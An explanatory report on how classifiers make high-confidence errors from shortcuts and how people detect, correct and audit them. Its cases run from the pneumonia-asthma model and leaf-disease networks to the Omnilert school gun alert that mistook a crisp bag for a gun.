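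*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a more general result by Lin and colleagues (2022) that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires outside information, either new data for which their predictions differ (such as pictures of white dogs) or an expert's judgement. In medicine, the new data may be unavailable because doctors can't ethically withhold care from patients to find out who would have died without it.

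### Why did asthma seem to protect patients?

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a rule-learning program in that project produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed care.

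Every label in these data was correct. More records from the same hospitals would only have made the estimate more precise. Doctors needed a label for whether a patient would die if sent home, but nobody had recorded that for patients in intensive care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The researchers still went ahead only with models that people could read. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they couldn't see. For example, the network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women had received more intensive treatment too.

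### How an additive model showed the problem

Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data two decades later with a generalized additive model, which has the form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and b is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a graph of how one feature changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no pairs. Because the score is the sum of b and the values read from these graphs, a doctor can see exactly what asthma contributes without an attribution method such as SHAP.

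The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 features for each. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
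| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these tasks, then, people could read the model at almost no cost in accuracy.

The model with pairs had 56 graphs, and the one for asthma showed the same misleading drop in risk. A doctor can set this graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose the baseline and a patient's other features add up to −2.5 and asthma contributes −0.5. The total is −3, so the model predicts a 4.7% risk of death, or survival with 0.953 confidence. Setting the asthma graph to zero raises the predicted risk to 7.6%, and redrawing it at +0.5 raises it to 11.9%. The data don't determine the +0.5, so its accuracy depends on the doctor's judgment.

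The graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, possibly because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the old rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers noticed these patterns only after seeing the additive model, and they believe the neural network of the 1990s had learned them too. If so, the earlier team was right to worry about what else its network had learned.

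Caruana and colleagues don't report how accurate the model was after an edit, and their test data couldn't have shown whether the edit was an improvement. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so removing the asthma graph would probably lower the AUC even if it led to better decisions. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that the unedited model is correct for insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit wants to know who would die without that care.

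Reading every graph also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The model for the second task had 3,956 features and 4,456 graphs. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six graphs that contributed most to the prediction. This kind of inspection could easily miss a misleading graph that affects few people.

### Tools for editing the graphs

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that lets doctors edit such a model by reshaping its graphs on a screen. One panel immediately recalculates the model's performance, and another shows which kinds of patient the edit affects. A third records each change and the reason for it, and lets doctors undo it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents the same program as a way for experts and data scientists to align a model with their knowledge and values.

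In one example, doctors replace the predicted pneumonia risk between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. Caruana and colleagues had seen a jump at about 86 in their own model and couldn't tell whether it was noise or a sign that doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Smoothing the graph corrects the jump if it is noise, but hides any real difference in treatment. The program can show how an edit changes the predictions, but the doctor still has to know why the jump is there.

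Sometimes constraining the shape of a graph is enough, and the features don't have to change. The pneumonia model predicted lower risk above age 100, where there were very few patients. In his 2022 slides, Caruana fixes this by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as age rises.

### Deleting or re-encoding a feature

Deleting a feature and retraining is simpler than editing a graph, but a correlated feature can take its place. The pneumonia data also record wheezing. Suppose 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 10% of the others, and that asthma contributes −0.5 to the score and wheezing +0.2. If a developer deletes asthma and retrains a linear model, the weight on wheezing becomes:

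0.2 + (0.60 − 0.10) × (−0.5) = −0.05

After retraining without the asthma feature, wheezing appears to lower the risk slightly, so the error has moved to a feature that nobody suspected. (The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.) Setting the asthma graph to zero in the trained model, without retraining, leaves wheezing at +0.2. It can therefore be better to keep a suspect feature during training, so that it absorbs the misleading pattern, and remove its contribution afterwards. This works less well when two features are too closely correlated for training to separate their effects, and any graphs that pair the suspect feature with others also need editing.

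Re-encoding changes how a feature records information. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered every patient's actual heart rate, most of its patients would have values that were absent from the model's training data. Recording "not measured" as a separate feature would identify the missing measurements, but estimating the risk at ordinary heart rates would still require new data.

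Coarser encoding can also discard useful information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 76 to 79, the AUC fell by about 0.01. A loss of that size may be acceptable if the detail is misleading. The developers of the Dutch truck-inspection model removed time and place features altogether.

### Penalising reliance on marked inputs

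Nobody can delete "the background" from a photograph classifier, because the background occupies different pixels in each picture. Ross and colleagues give another reason not to delete inputs, which is that experts may mark the wrong ones. Their method leaves the inputs in place and penalises the classifier for relying on those an expert has marked:

loss = −Σ yₙₖ ln pₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × ∂(Σₖ ln pₙₖ)/∂xₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

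The first term is the usual loss, in which pₙₖ is the probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the second term, Aₙd is 1 if the expert has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would alter the logarithms of the class probabilities, so this term penalizes sensitivity to marked features. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

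In the white-dog example, three pairs of weights on colour and nose shape fitted the training pictures equally well. Suppose an expert marks colour as irrelevant. With two classes and logistic regression, the derivative is w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight on colour and p is the probability of "cat". For a training cat with p = 0.953, the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is:

| Weight on colour | Weight on nose shape | Usual loss | Penalty |
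|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 0 |

The penalty favours the third classifier, which labels white dogs correctly, although the training data still contain no white dogs.

Using logarithms matters for confident predictions because a small change in the input hardly changes a confident classifier's probability. For the same cat and a colour weight of 3, the derivative of p is only 0.14, compared with 2.7 in absolute value for the logarithms. A penalty on the probability would therefore have little effect on the predictions that cause high-confidence errors. Ross and colleagues found that penalising the logarithms worked best in practice.

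One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each image. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in testing it was random. A network without the penalty got 99.6% of the training digits right but only 55% of the test digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on ordinary digits.

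In another test, the researchers joined four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements from breast-cancer data, so that either set could help predict the class. Average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised those measurements during training, accuracy was almost identical with and without them.

The method needs marks on only some of the examples. On the coloured grids, marking the corners on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

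Choosing the penalty's strength, λ₁, is harder. Developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours the weakest penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the classifier does no better than guessing.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the program can train a series of classifiers and penalise each for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used most. An expert then chooses the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits, the second classifier relied so little on the grey squares that it reached ordinary accuracy, but the last ones began to use the squares again in some cases.

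### Correcting explanations one at a time

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) collect the expert's marks in a dialogue. Their program, CAIPI, picks an example and shows the expert the classifier's label and an explanation for it. The explanation comes from LIME, which alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. If the label is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts, the expert marks them. The program then adds copies of the example to the training data with the same label but with the marked parts changed. For example, if the classifier had recognised a black dog only by its colour, the program would add copies of the dog in other colours.

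This works with any kind of classifier, whereas the penalty requires one whose derivatives a program can calculate. Teso and Kersting tested it on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading corner squares. The network's test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 85% with three or five, about the same as with the penalty. But a program simulated the expert and correctly marked the misleading square in every training image.

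The effect of corrections also depends on the kind of classifier. On the coloured grids, a classifier that tended to spread its weight over many features kept using both rules regardless of the corrections. Another, designed to use few features, moved clearly towards the rule the corrections favoured.

In Teso and Kersting's experiments, CAIPI chose the examples on which the classifier was least certain, so people would rarely see a confident error. A developer could instead show experts a random sample of confident predictions. A correct prediction made for a bad reason can reveal a shortcut before it causes an error. When the predicted label is wrong, however, CAIPI collects only the correct label and doesn't use the explanation.

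Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried explanation-based correction on a real scientific problem, telling healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. One of their networks used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a normal camera, and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 99%. This was suspiciously high, since about half the infected samples had no visible spots. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network showed that it recognised infected leaves by the nutrient gel under them.

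A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. That one judgement was enough to mark the background in every image, and the researchers retrained the network with a version of the penalty used by Ross and colleagues. They had no images without the misleading gel, so they tested both networks on images in which they had replaced the background with average values:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
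|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy by four points on familiar images but raised it by 6 to 32 points on altered ones. The corrected network is more accurate overall if more than about 11% of the images in use resemble those in the last row and the rest resemble those in the first. With the milder replacement in the second row, the threshold is 40%. A farmer's field has no nutrient gel, so the original 99% would be a poor guide to accuracy there.

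The method worked less well on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network fully ignore the background. Colour images carry much less information about the leaf, so the network had less to use in place of the shortcut. In such a case it may be better to measure something new, here the additional wavelengths.

Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. It stopped relying on the tag, and its accuracy over five kinds of animal and vehicle fell from 78% to 73%. We would expect a fall if the tag had been helping, but the fall doesn't show whether the network now recognises horses by their shape.

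In an online study by the same group, 106 participants watched a simulated classifier improve until it made no mistakes. Explanations based on a wrong rule still hurt participants' trust, even when the predictions were right. In the studies described earlier, explanations made people accept more answers. The results may differ because the researchers had told these participants the correct rule. The participants only watched, so the study doesn't show that correcting a classifier makes people trust it more.

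### Disabling learned text features

In a neural network for text, the useful unit may be a feature that the network has learned from many words. In *FIND* (2020), people see each learned feature as a word cloud and choose the class it fits. If they associate the words with positive reviews but the network counts the feature towards "negative", they can disable the feature, which sets all its connections to the output to zero. The program then retrains the output layer on the original data while keeping the remaining features fixed.

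This gives people a few word clouds to judge instead of thousands of predictions. It would suit the tweet classifier that treated "panera" as positive, if one learned feature carried most of that association. If that feature also responded to useful words, disabling it would discard their signal too. Retraining on the original data can also bring the error back, because the data still contains the misleading association and the output layer can give more weight to any other feature that partly captures it.

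### When a missing measurement hides a class

Sometimes an error can't be corrected with the existing features, and people can't supply the right labels either. Zhao, Zhang and Zhou, in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2021), imagine community health centres that diagnose patients with a cough and breathing difficulties. The centres have no CT scanners, so their doctors record patients with lung cancer as having asthma or pneumonia. A classifier trained on these records has no third class for lung cancer.

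Zhao and colleagues first train a classifier that can decline to answer when its confidence is low. If it declines too often even with more training data, they suspect a hidden class and consider collecting new features. Ordinary feature selection requires the values in advance, so they instead measure each candidate feature on a few examples and discard the worst half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and a budget of 2,400 measurements, each round uses 800. The winning feature is measured on 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 examples, compared with 300 if the budget had been split equally. The program then retrains the classifier with that feature and uses it on the cases the first classifier declined.

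They tested this on 2,000 handwritten digits described by six sets of features, using one set at a time as the original and hiding some of the digits under wrong labels. The budget is the share of all possible new measurements that the program could buy:

| Original features | No new features | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest set | 57.5% | 71.1% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
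| Strongest set | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.5% |

New measurements helped a great deal when the original ones were poor, but not at all when the original ones were good. In a second test, the researchers used data from nine body-worn sensors and labelled jogging as walking or running. The program chose one of the two best additional sensors in eight of nine cases.

This method assumes that confident predictions are correct. Zhao and colleagues leave confident errors caused by missing features to future work. If the classifier confidently labels some lung cancers as pneumonia, those patients will never reach the second stage. A health centre could check for such errors by sending a random sample of its confidently classified patients for scans elsewhere. If 2% of those patients actually had cancer, 200 scans would reveal about four cases, which should be enough to raise suspicion but too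 few to train on.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* credits Li and colleagues with documenting this in 2023 as the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. Suppose every cat in the training pictures is indoors and not black, and every dog is outdoors and black. Nose shape also separates them, but it is recorded on half the scale of the other two features. If training finds the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give z = 3 for each cat and −3 for each dog, colour and background each contribute 1.33 to the score and nose shape contributes 0.33. Without colour, background contributes 2.4 and nose shape 0.6:

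| Animal | With colour | Without colour |
|---|---|---|
| White dog outdoors | "dog" at 0.58 | "dog" at 0.95 |
| White dog indoors | "cat" at 0.91 | "cat" at 0.86 |
| Black dog indoors | "dog" at 0.58 | "cat" at 0.86 |

Removing colour helps with white dogs outdoors, but the classifier then makes high-confidence errors on black dogs indoors, which it had labelled correctly before. A developer who checked only that the classifier no longer used colour would count this as a success. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises common evaluations because they confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it now uses features relevant to the task. The survey also notes that researchers rarely compare their correction methods with similar ones, so there is little basis for ranking the methods described here.

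Shortcuts may also interact in ways that are hard to predict. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method that aims to reduce, but not eliminate, the influence of several shortcuts at once in image and text models. It suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves this interaction to further study.

One response is to alter the examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes how developers increasingly use generative models to replace a picture's background, remove a watermark or rewrite an irrelevant phrase while keeping the label. The results are more realistic versions of CAIPI's altered copies. But any collection of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. In the example above, changing only the animals' colour would still let the classifier rely on the background. If colour and background both varied independently of the species, nose shape would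 be the only one of the three features to fit all the labels.

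## How can one tell that a correction worked, and catch new errors in use?

A correction has worked if the new version makes fewer mistakes on fresh, randomly drawn cases while people review the same share of cases as before. Counting high-confidence errors before and after isn't enough, because a developer can bring that count to zero without changing any of the classifier's answers. Once the classifier is in use, people have to keep checking some of its confident predictions, and the result of each check has to reach whoever acts on it.

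### Lower scores, same answers

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a neural network, divides the network's raw class scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, the confidence score becomes:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T))

A white dog with z = 3 scores 0.953 as a cat when T is 1, 0.818 when T is 2 and 0.731 when T is 3. The classifier still labels it a cat each time, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network classifiers* (2023) describes how a temperature near 0 puts all the probability on one class, and a very high one makes all classes equally probable.

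Developers normally choose the temperature T that best fits the labels of some held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. But if a manager judges a repair by the number of errors with confidence above 0.9, raising T far enough will meet the target without correcting any errors.

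Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 cases a week and staff have time to review the 2,000 least confident. The table compares the original with three changes:

| Version | Errors scored 0.9 or higher | Errors among the 8,000 nobody reviews | Error rate in those 8,000 | Errors in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 120 | 1.5% | 600 |
| High temperature | 0 | 120 | 1.5% | 600 |
| Known errors repeated in training | 20 | 160 | 2.0% | 750 |
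| New examples added | 40 | 60 | 0.75% | 540 |

The high temperature removes every high-confidence error but has no practical benefit. With two classes, it leaves the predictions in the same order of confidence, so the same 8,000 go unreviewed. (With more classes, the order can shift a little.) If staff kept 0.9 as their threshold for review, they would catch more errors but have to review far more cases. Repeating known errors in training also looks like an improvement if one counts only errors scored 0.9 or higher, but it makes the classifier worse on every other measure in the table.

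### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of predictions that an organisation accepts without review, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. The fourth column of the table gives the risk at 80% coverage. The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage, from only the most confident predictions to all of them. A better version has a lower curve. If two curves cross, the better version depends on how many cases people can review.

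Risk normally falls as coverage shrinks, because the remaining predictions are the more confident ones. A blind spot can reverse this, so that a stricter threshold makes the accepted predictions less reliable. If 40 of the original version's errors are white dogs with the highest scores, accepting only the top 2,000 predictions gives a risk of at least 2%, compared with 1.5% at 80% coverage.

A single error rate also leaves out how much harm an error does. Chen (2022), in *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier*, uses a formula from Casati and colleagues. If a right prediction is worth 1, a case sent to a person 0 and a wrong prediction −k, the average value per case is:

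V = (1 − ρ) × (α − k(1 − α))

Here ρ is the share of cases sent to people and α is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. With k = 100, the original version in the table has a value of 0.8 × (0.985 − 1.5) = −0.41, so the organisation would do better to send every case to a person. The version with new examples has a value of 0.8 × (0.9925 − 0.75) = 0.19. The break-even error rate is 1/(k + 1), here about 1%.

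For a calibrated classifier, the same reasoning gives k/(k + 1) as the best threshold. With k = 19, the threshold is 0.95, so every white dog at 0.953 confidence passes it.

### Which cases should the test use?

The errors that prompted the correction are a poor test of it. The developer has probably trained the new version on them, and even if not, the old version got them all wrong, so the new one cannot do worse on them. Suppose the old and new versions are each wrong on 5% of cases, but both are wrong on only 3%. The new version corrects 40% of the old one's errors but is no more accurate overall, because it makes as many new errors on other cases. Retraining a neural network on the same data can be enough to produce such a difference.

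Fresh cases drawn at random from current traffic avoid this problem. They should come from after the correction, because inputs change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted. So a temperature fitted to last year's cases may be wrong for this year's.

A random sample may contain few cases from the blind spot, so the affected slice needs its own sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures labelled "cat", overall calibration was perfect despite the errors on white dogs, so it can't show whether a repair worked. Calibration within slices can show that a repair worked if errors among confident predictions fall to about the number the scores imply for white dogs and don't rise for white cats or black dogs.

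A few successes are weak evidence that a correction worked. If the new version correctly classifies 100 white dogs it hasn't seen before, with no mistakes, its true error rate on them could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

### How many labelled predictions does a test need?

Suppose a developer hopes that a correction has halved the error rate among accepted predictions, from 1% to 0.5%. The usual formula for the number of labelled predictions per version is:

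n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is about 4,700. People would find around 47 errors in the old version's sample and 23 in the new one's. With 500 predictions per version, they would expect to find five errors in the old version's sample and two or three in the new one's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

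The formula assumes independent samples. Ten consecutive frames from one security camera contain much less information than ten frames from different cameras. If errors within each group of ten consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 5.5 times as many frames, or about 26,000 per version.

Running both versions on the same inputs takes less labeling. Suppose the new version corrects errors on 0.6% of inputs and introduces errors on 0.1%, so the error rate still falls from 1% to 0.5%. About 2,200 inputs are then enough to compare the versions. People need to label only the 15 or so inputs on which the versions disagree, because when both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. These labels show which version is better, but measuring how often either one is wrong still requires labeling a random sample of all the predictions.

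Reviewers' mistakes further increase the number of labels needed. If reviewers misjudge 1% of two-class cases at random, true error rates of 1% and 0.5% will look like 1.98% and 1.49%, and detecting the difference will take about 11,100 labels per version. At the higher rate, half of the apparent errors would be reviewers' mistakes. A second person's check is therefore worth adding for every case where the reviewer and the classifier disagree, about 93 in a sample of 4,700.

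### When an update fails on cases that users trusted

A more accurate version of a classifier can make its users worse off. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an experienced user knows which 20 to handle herself. An update that raises accuracy to 85% might correct five of the 20 errors and introduce none, or it might correct 15 and introduce ten new ones. In the second case, she keeps accepting the 80 answers she had learned to trust, although ten are now wrong, and gains nothing from the 15 corrections until she notices them.

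Bansal and colleagues tested how updating a classifier affects the people who use its advice in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at the 75th decision. Teams did better than before when the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no errors on cases the old version got right. When it did introduce such errors, teams did worse even though the advice was more accurate overall. Their performance dropped after the update and then settled as people learned the new pattern of errors.

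The researchers also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data made classifiers more accurate, but compatibility with the old version could be surprisingly low. Developers who collect examples to repair a blind spot therefore need to check for regressions, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier had such a regression when it stopped using colour and began to mislabel black dogs indoors.

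One way to limit regressions is to change the training loss:

loss = usual loss on all examples + λ × usual loss on the examples the old version got right

A larger λ preserves more of the old version's correct answers but may make the new version less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to the cases that each user sees. It reports that this improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7%, plus or minus 17.0, so the benefit varied widely. Some variants made the trade-off about 20% worse for some users.

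The penalty protects the old version's right answers even when it reached them for bad reasons. If the old version recognised black dogs only by colour, protecting those answers makes the new version more likely to keep using colour. A developer may have to accept some regressions, and should then tell users which kinds of case have changed.

### What confidence-based routing leaves unchecked

An organisation that sends only a deployed classifier's low-confidence cases to people misses high-confidence errors, and may also misjudge how well the classifier is working. If errors among the confident predictions doubled, the reviewed cases might look the same as before.

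Random audits fill this gap. Each week, staff label a random sample of the predictions that the classifier was confident enough to handle alone. Each of these predictions is equally likely to be selected, so the sample's error rate estimates the error rate for all of them. The searches described earlier, which pick suspicious predictions, find more errors per label but can't provide this estimate.

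Random audits are slow to reveal a small blind spot. Suppose a new kind of input causes ten confident errors a week among 8,000 accepted predictions, and staff audit 200 of those predictions at random. The chance of finding at least one of the ten errors is about 22% in the first week and takes 12 weeks to reach 95%. A single error also won't show which kind of input is causing the problem. An organisation could split its labelling budget between a random audit and a search for similar cases around any errors the audit finds.

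### A rejector built on human knowledge

A rejector decides which predictions to send to people, usually by applying a confidence threshold. Chen built SceneRejector, which ignores the confidence score and checks which objects a classifier used to label a photograph of a room.

Chen first listed the objects that matter for each kind of room. Crowd workers had rated their relevance from 1 to 20, using the method of Sharifi Noorian and colleagues. Generic terms such as "room" and "wall" scored highly, so Chen combined the ratings with a statistic that favours objects common in one kind of room and rare in the others. The resulting list for kitchens includes a stove, an oven and a dishwasher.

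For each new picture, one program maps the pixels that most influenced the classifier, and another identifies the objects there. A decision tree then accepts or rejects the classifier's answer. Each kind of room has its own tree, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Ideally, the tree would reject "kitchen" if the classifier had relied on a chair and the ceiling.

Chen reports that SceneRejector caught high-confidence errors, though the researchers had planted them. It also produced more value than confidence thresholds in some cases, particularly when the classifier was poorly calibrated, so a threshold is still the better choice for some classifiers. SceneRejector's object lists aren't purely human knowledge, since the one for bedrooms includes cats and a banner. In 27% of the pictures in one dataset and 19% in the other, the lists included none of the objects the classifier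 had used, which often left the rejector with little to judge.

A rejector can also learn a shortcut. When Chen included the true room type among the rejector's inputs, it accepted no living rooms, conference rooms or dormitory rooms, the three types that the classifier got wrong more often than right. The rejector had learned which room types were difficult and made little use of the objects, so Chen removed room type from the inputs.

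### When people check every alarm

Some organisations have a person check every alarm, whatever its score. Baltimore County, Maryland, does this with Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating Doritos crisps after football practice.

Staff at the company looked first. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesman said that they verified the image, because it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

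| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The district receives the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a county police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

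Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched Allen. They found no weapon. The district's reviewers had made the right decision within two minutes, but that didn't stop the police response.

Under the district's procedure, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and they call the police if they validate one. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for their information, but the principal could still start a police response in another way. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to deal with the central office, so the rule may not have been clear to everyone.

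Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on the findings, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate text cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

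More information may have been lost on the way to the police. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica report, the principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon. Yet the officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. They claim that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

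The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts (15 in this case), training staff twice a year, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so everyone sees an alert in the same format. A stronger safeguard would be to replace the original picture with the cancellation when anyone opens it, and to require the police to confirm an alert's current status with the central office.

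Neither the district's account nor the company's published statements give a confidence score for the alert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the students' complaint puts it at 90%, but no court has ruled on their allegations. If the figure is right, it can't be both a calibrated probability and typical of the system's alerts, because the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

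Accounts also differ on the cause. The company blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. The inspector general wrote that the bag was not the perceived threat, and pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Adding pictures of crisp packets to the training data might fix the error if the company is right, but would do little if the inspector general is.

The inspector general found no bias in the system. Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. In reporting the finding, the Banner emphasises that the software doesn't consider race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a classifier that ignores race and gender can still make more errors on one group. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be better evidence.

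### The limits of checking alarms

Checking every alarm is practical only if there are few of them. The students' lawyer claims that Omnilert produces 12 false positives a day in the county. The Evolv scanners at the entrances of 27 Baltimore City high schools raise far more alarms. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 entries each morning set one off, or roughly 155 per school. Nearly all are for items such as laptops and drink containers.

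People who review alarms also can't catch the guns that a system misses. In January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a girl and then himself. According to a lawsuit described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the school's Omnilert system failed to detect his gun, and a district spokesman said that the student hadn't been close enough for an accurate reading. Staged tests, in which someone carries an imitation gun past the cameras while the building is empty, would reveal such misses. Random audits of camera images without alarms would hardly help, because guns are so rare.

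### How accurate are the reviewers?

The Kenwood picture also shows that two reviews of the same alert can reach opposite conclusions. The company's staff verified the image, but the district's reviewers cancelled the alert. The company's spokesman said that the image still looked like a gun to most people. The police had shown it to Allen, who said that it looked like a bag of crisps. The case shows that a second human check can correct the first, though one disputed image isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes.

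A high confidence score can make auditors less reliable. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, wrong advice misled people more when its stated confidence was high. Auditors should therefore record their own answer before they see the classifier's answer or score. This matters less for borderline cases, where a low score already gives auditors reason to doubt the classifier's answer.

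When real guns are rare, a reviewer who cancels every gun alert will look accurate but miss every gun. An organisation can measure how often reviewers miss guns by mixing test images with known answers into the queue. This can reveal that a reviewer misses 30 of 100 test guns, which would barely affect the overall agreement rate. The same method works for audits of confident predictions, with known high-confidence errors as the test cases. If auditors catch only 70% of these, an audit that finds errors in 0.7% of predictions suggests a true error rate of about 1%, provided that the real errors are as hard to spot as the test ones.

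## What happened when truck inspectors helped to repair a risk model?

Inspectors and data scientists at the Dutch transport inspectorate found several faults in a model for choosing which trucks to check, and they corrected some of them. But the published figures don't show that the model made fewer high-confidence errors afterwards, and nobody measured whether the inspectors trusted it more. Hoogland, who worked on the model as an intern, describes the project in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors* (2022).

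### The model and its data

The Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) checks trucks on Dutch roads for overloading, missing licences, excessive driving hours, unsafe transport of dangerous goods and tampering with the tachograph, the device that records a truck's speed and distance. Inspectors pick trucks from passing traffic, mostly by eye. In 2019 the ILT's data scientists began building a model that would add a risk score based on records an inspector can't see from the roadside.

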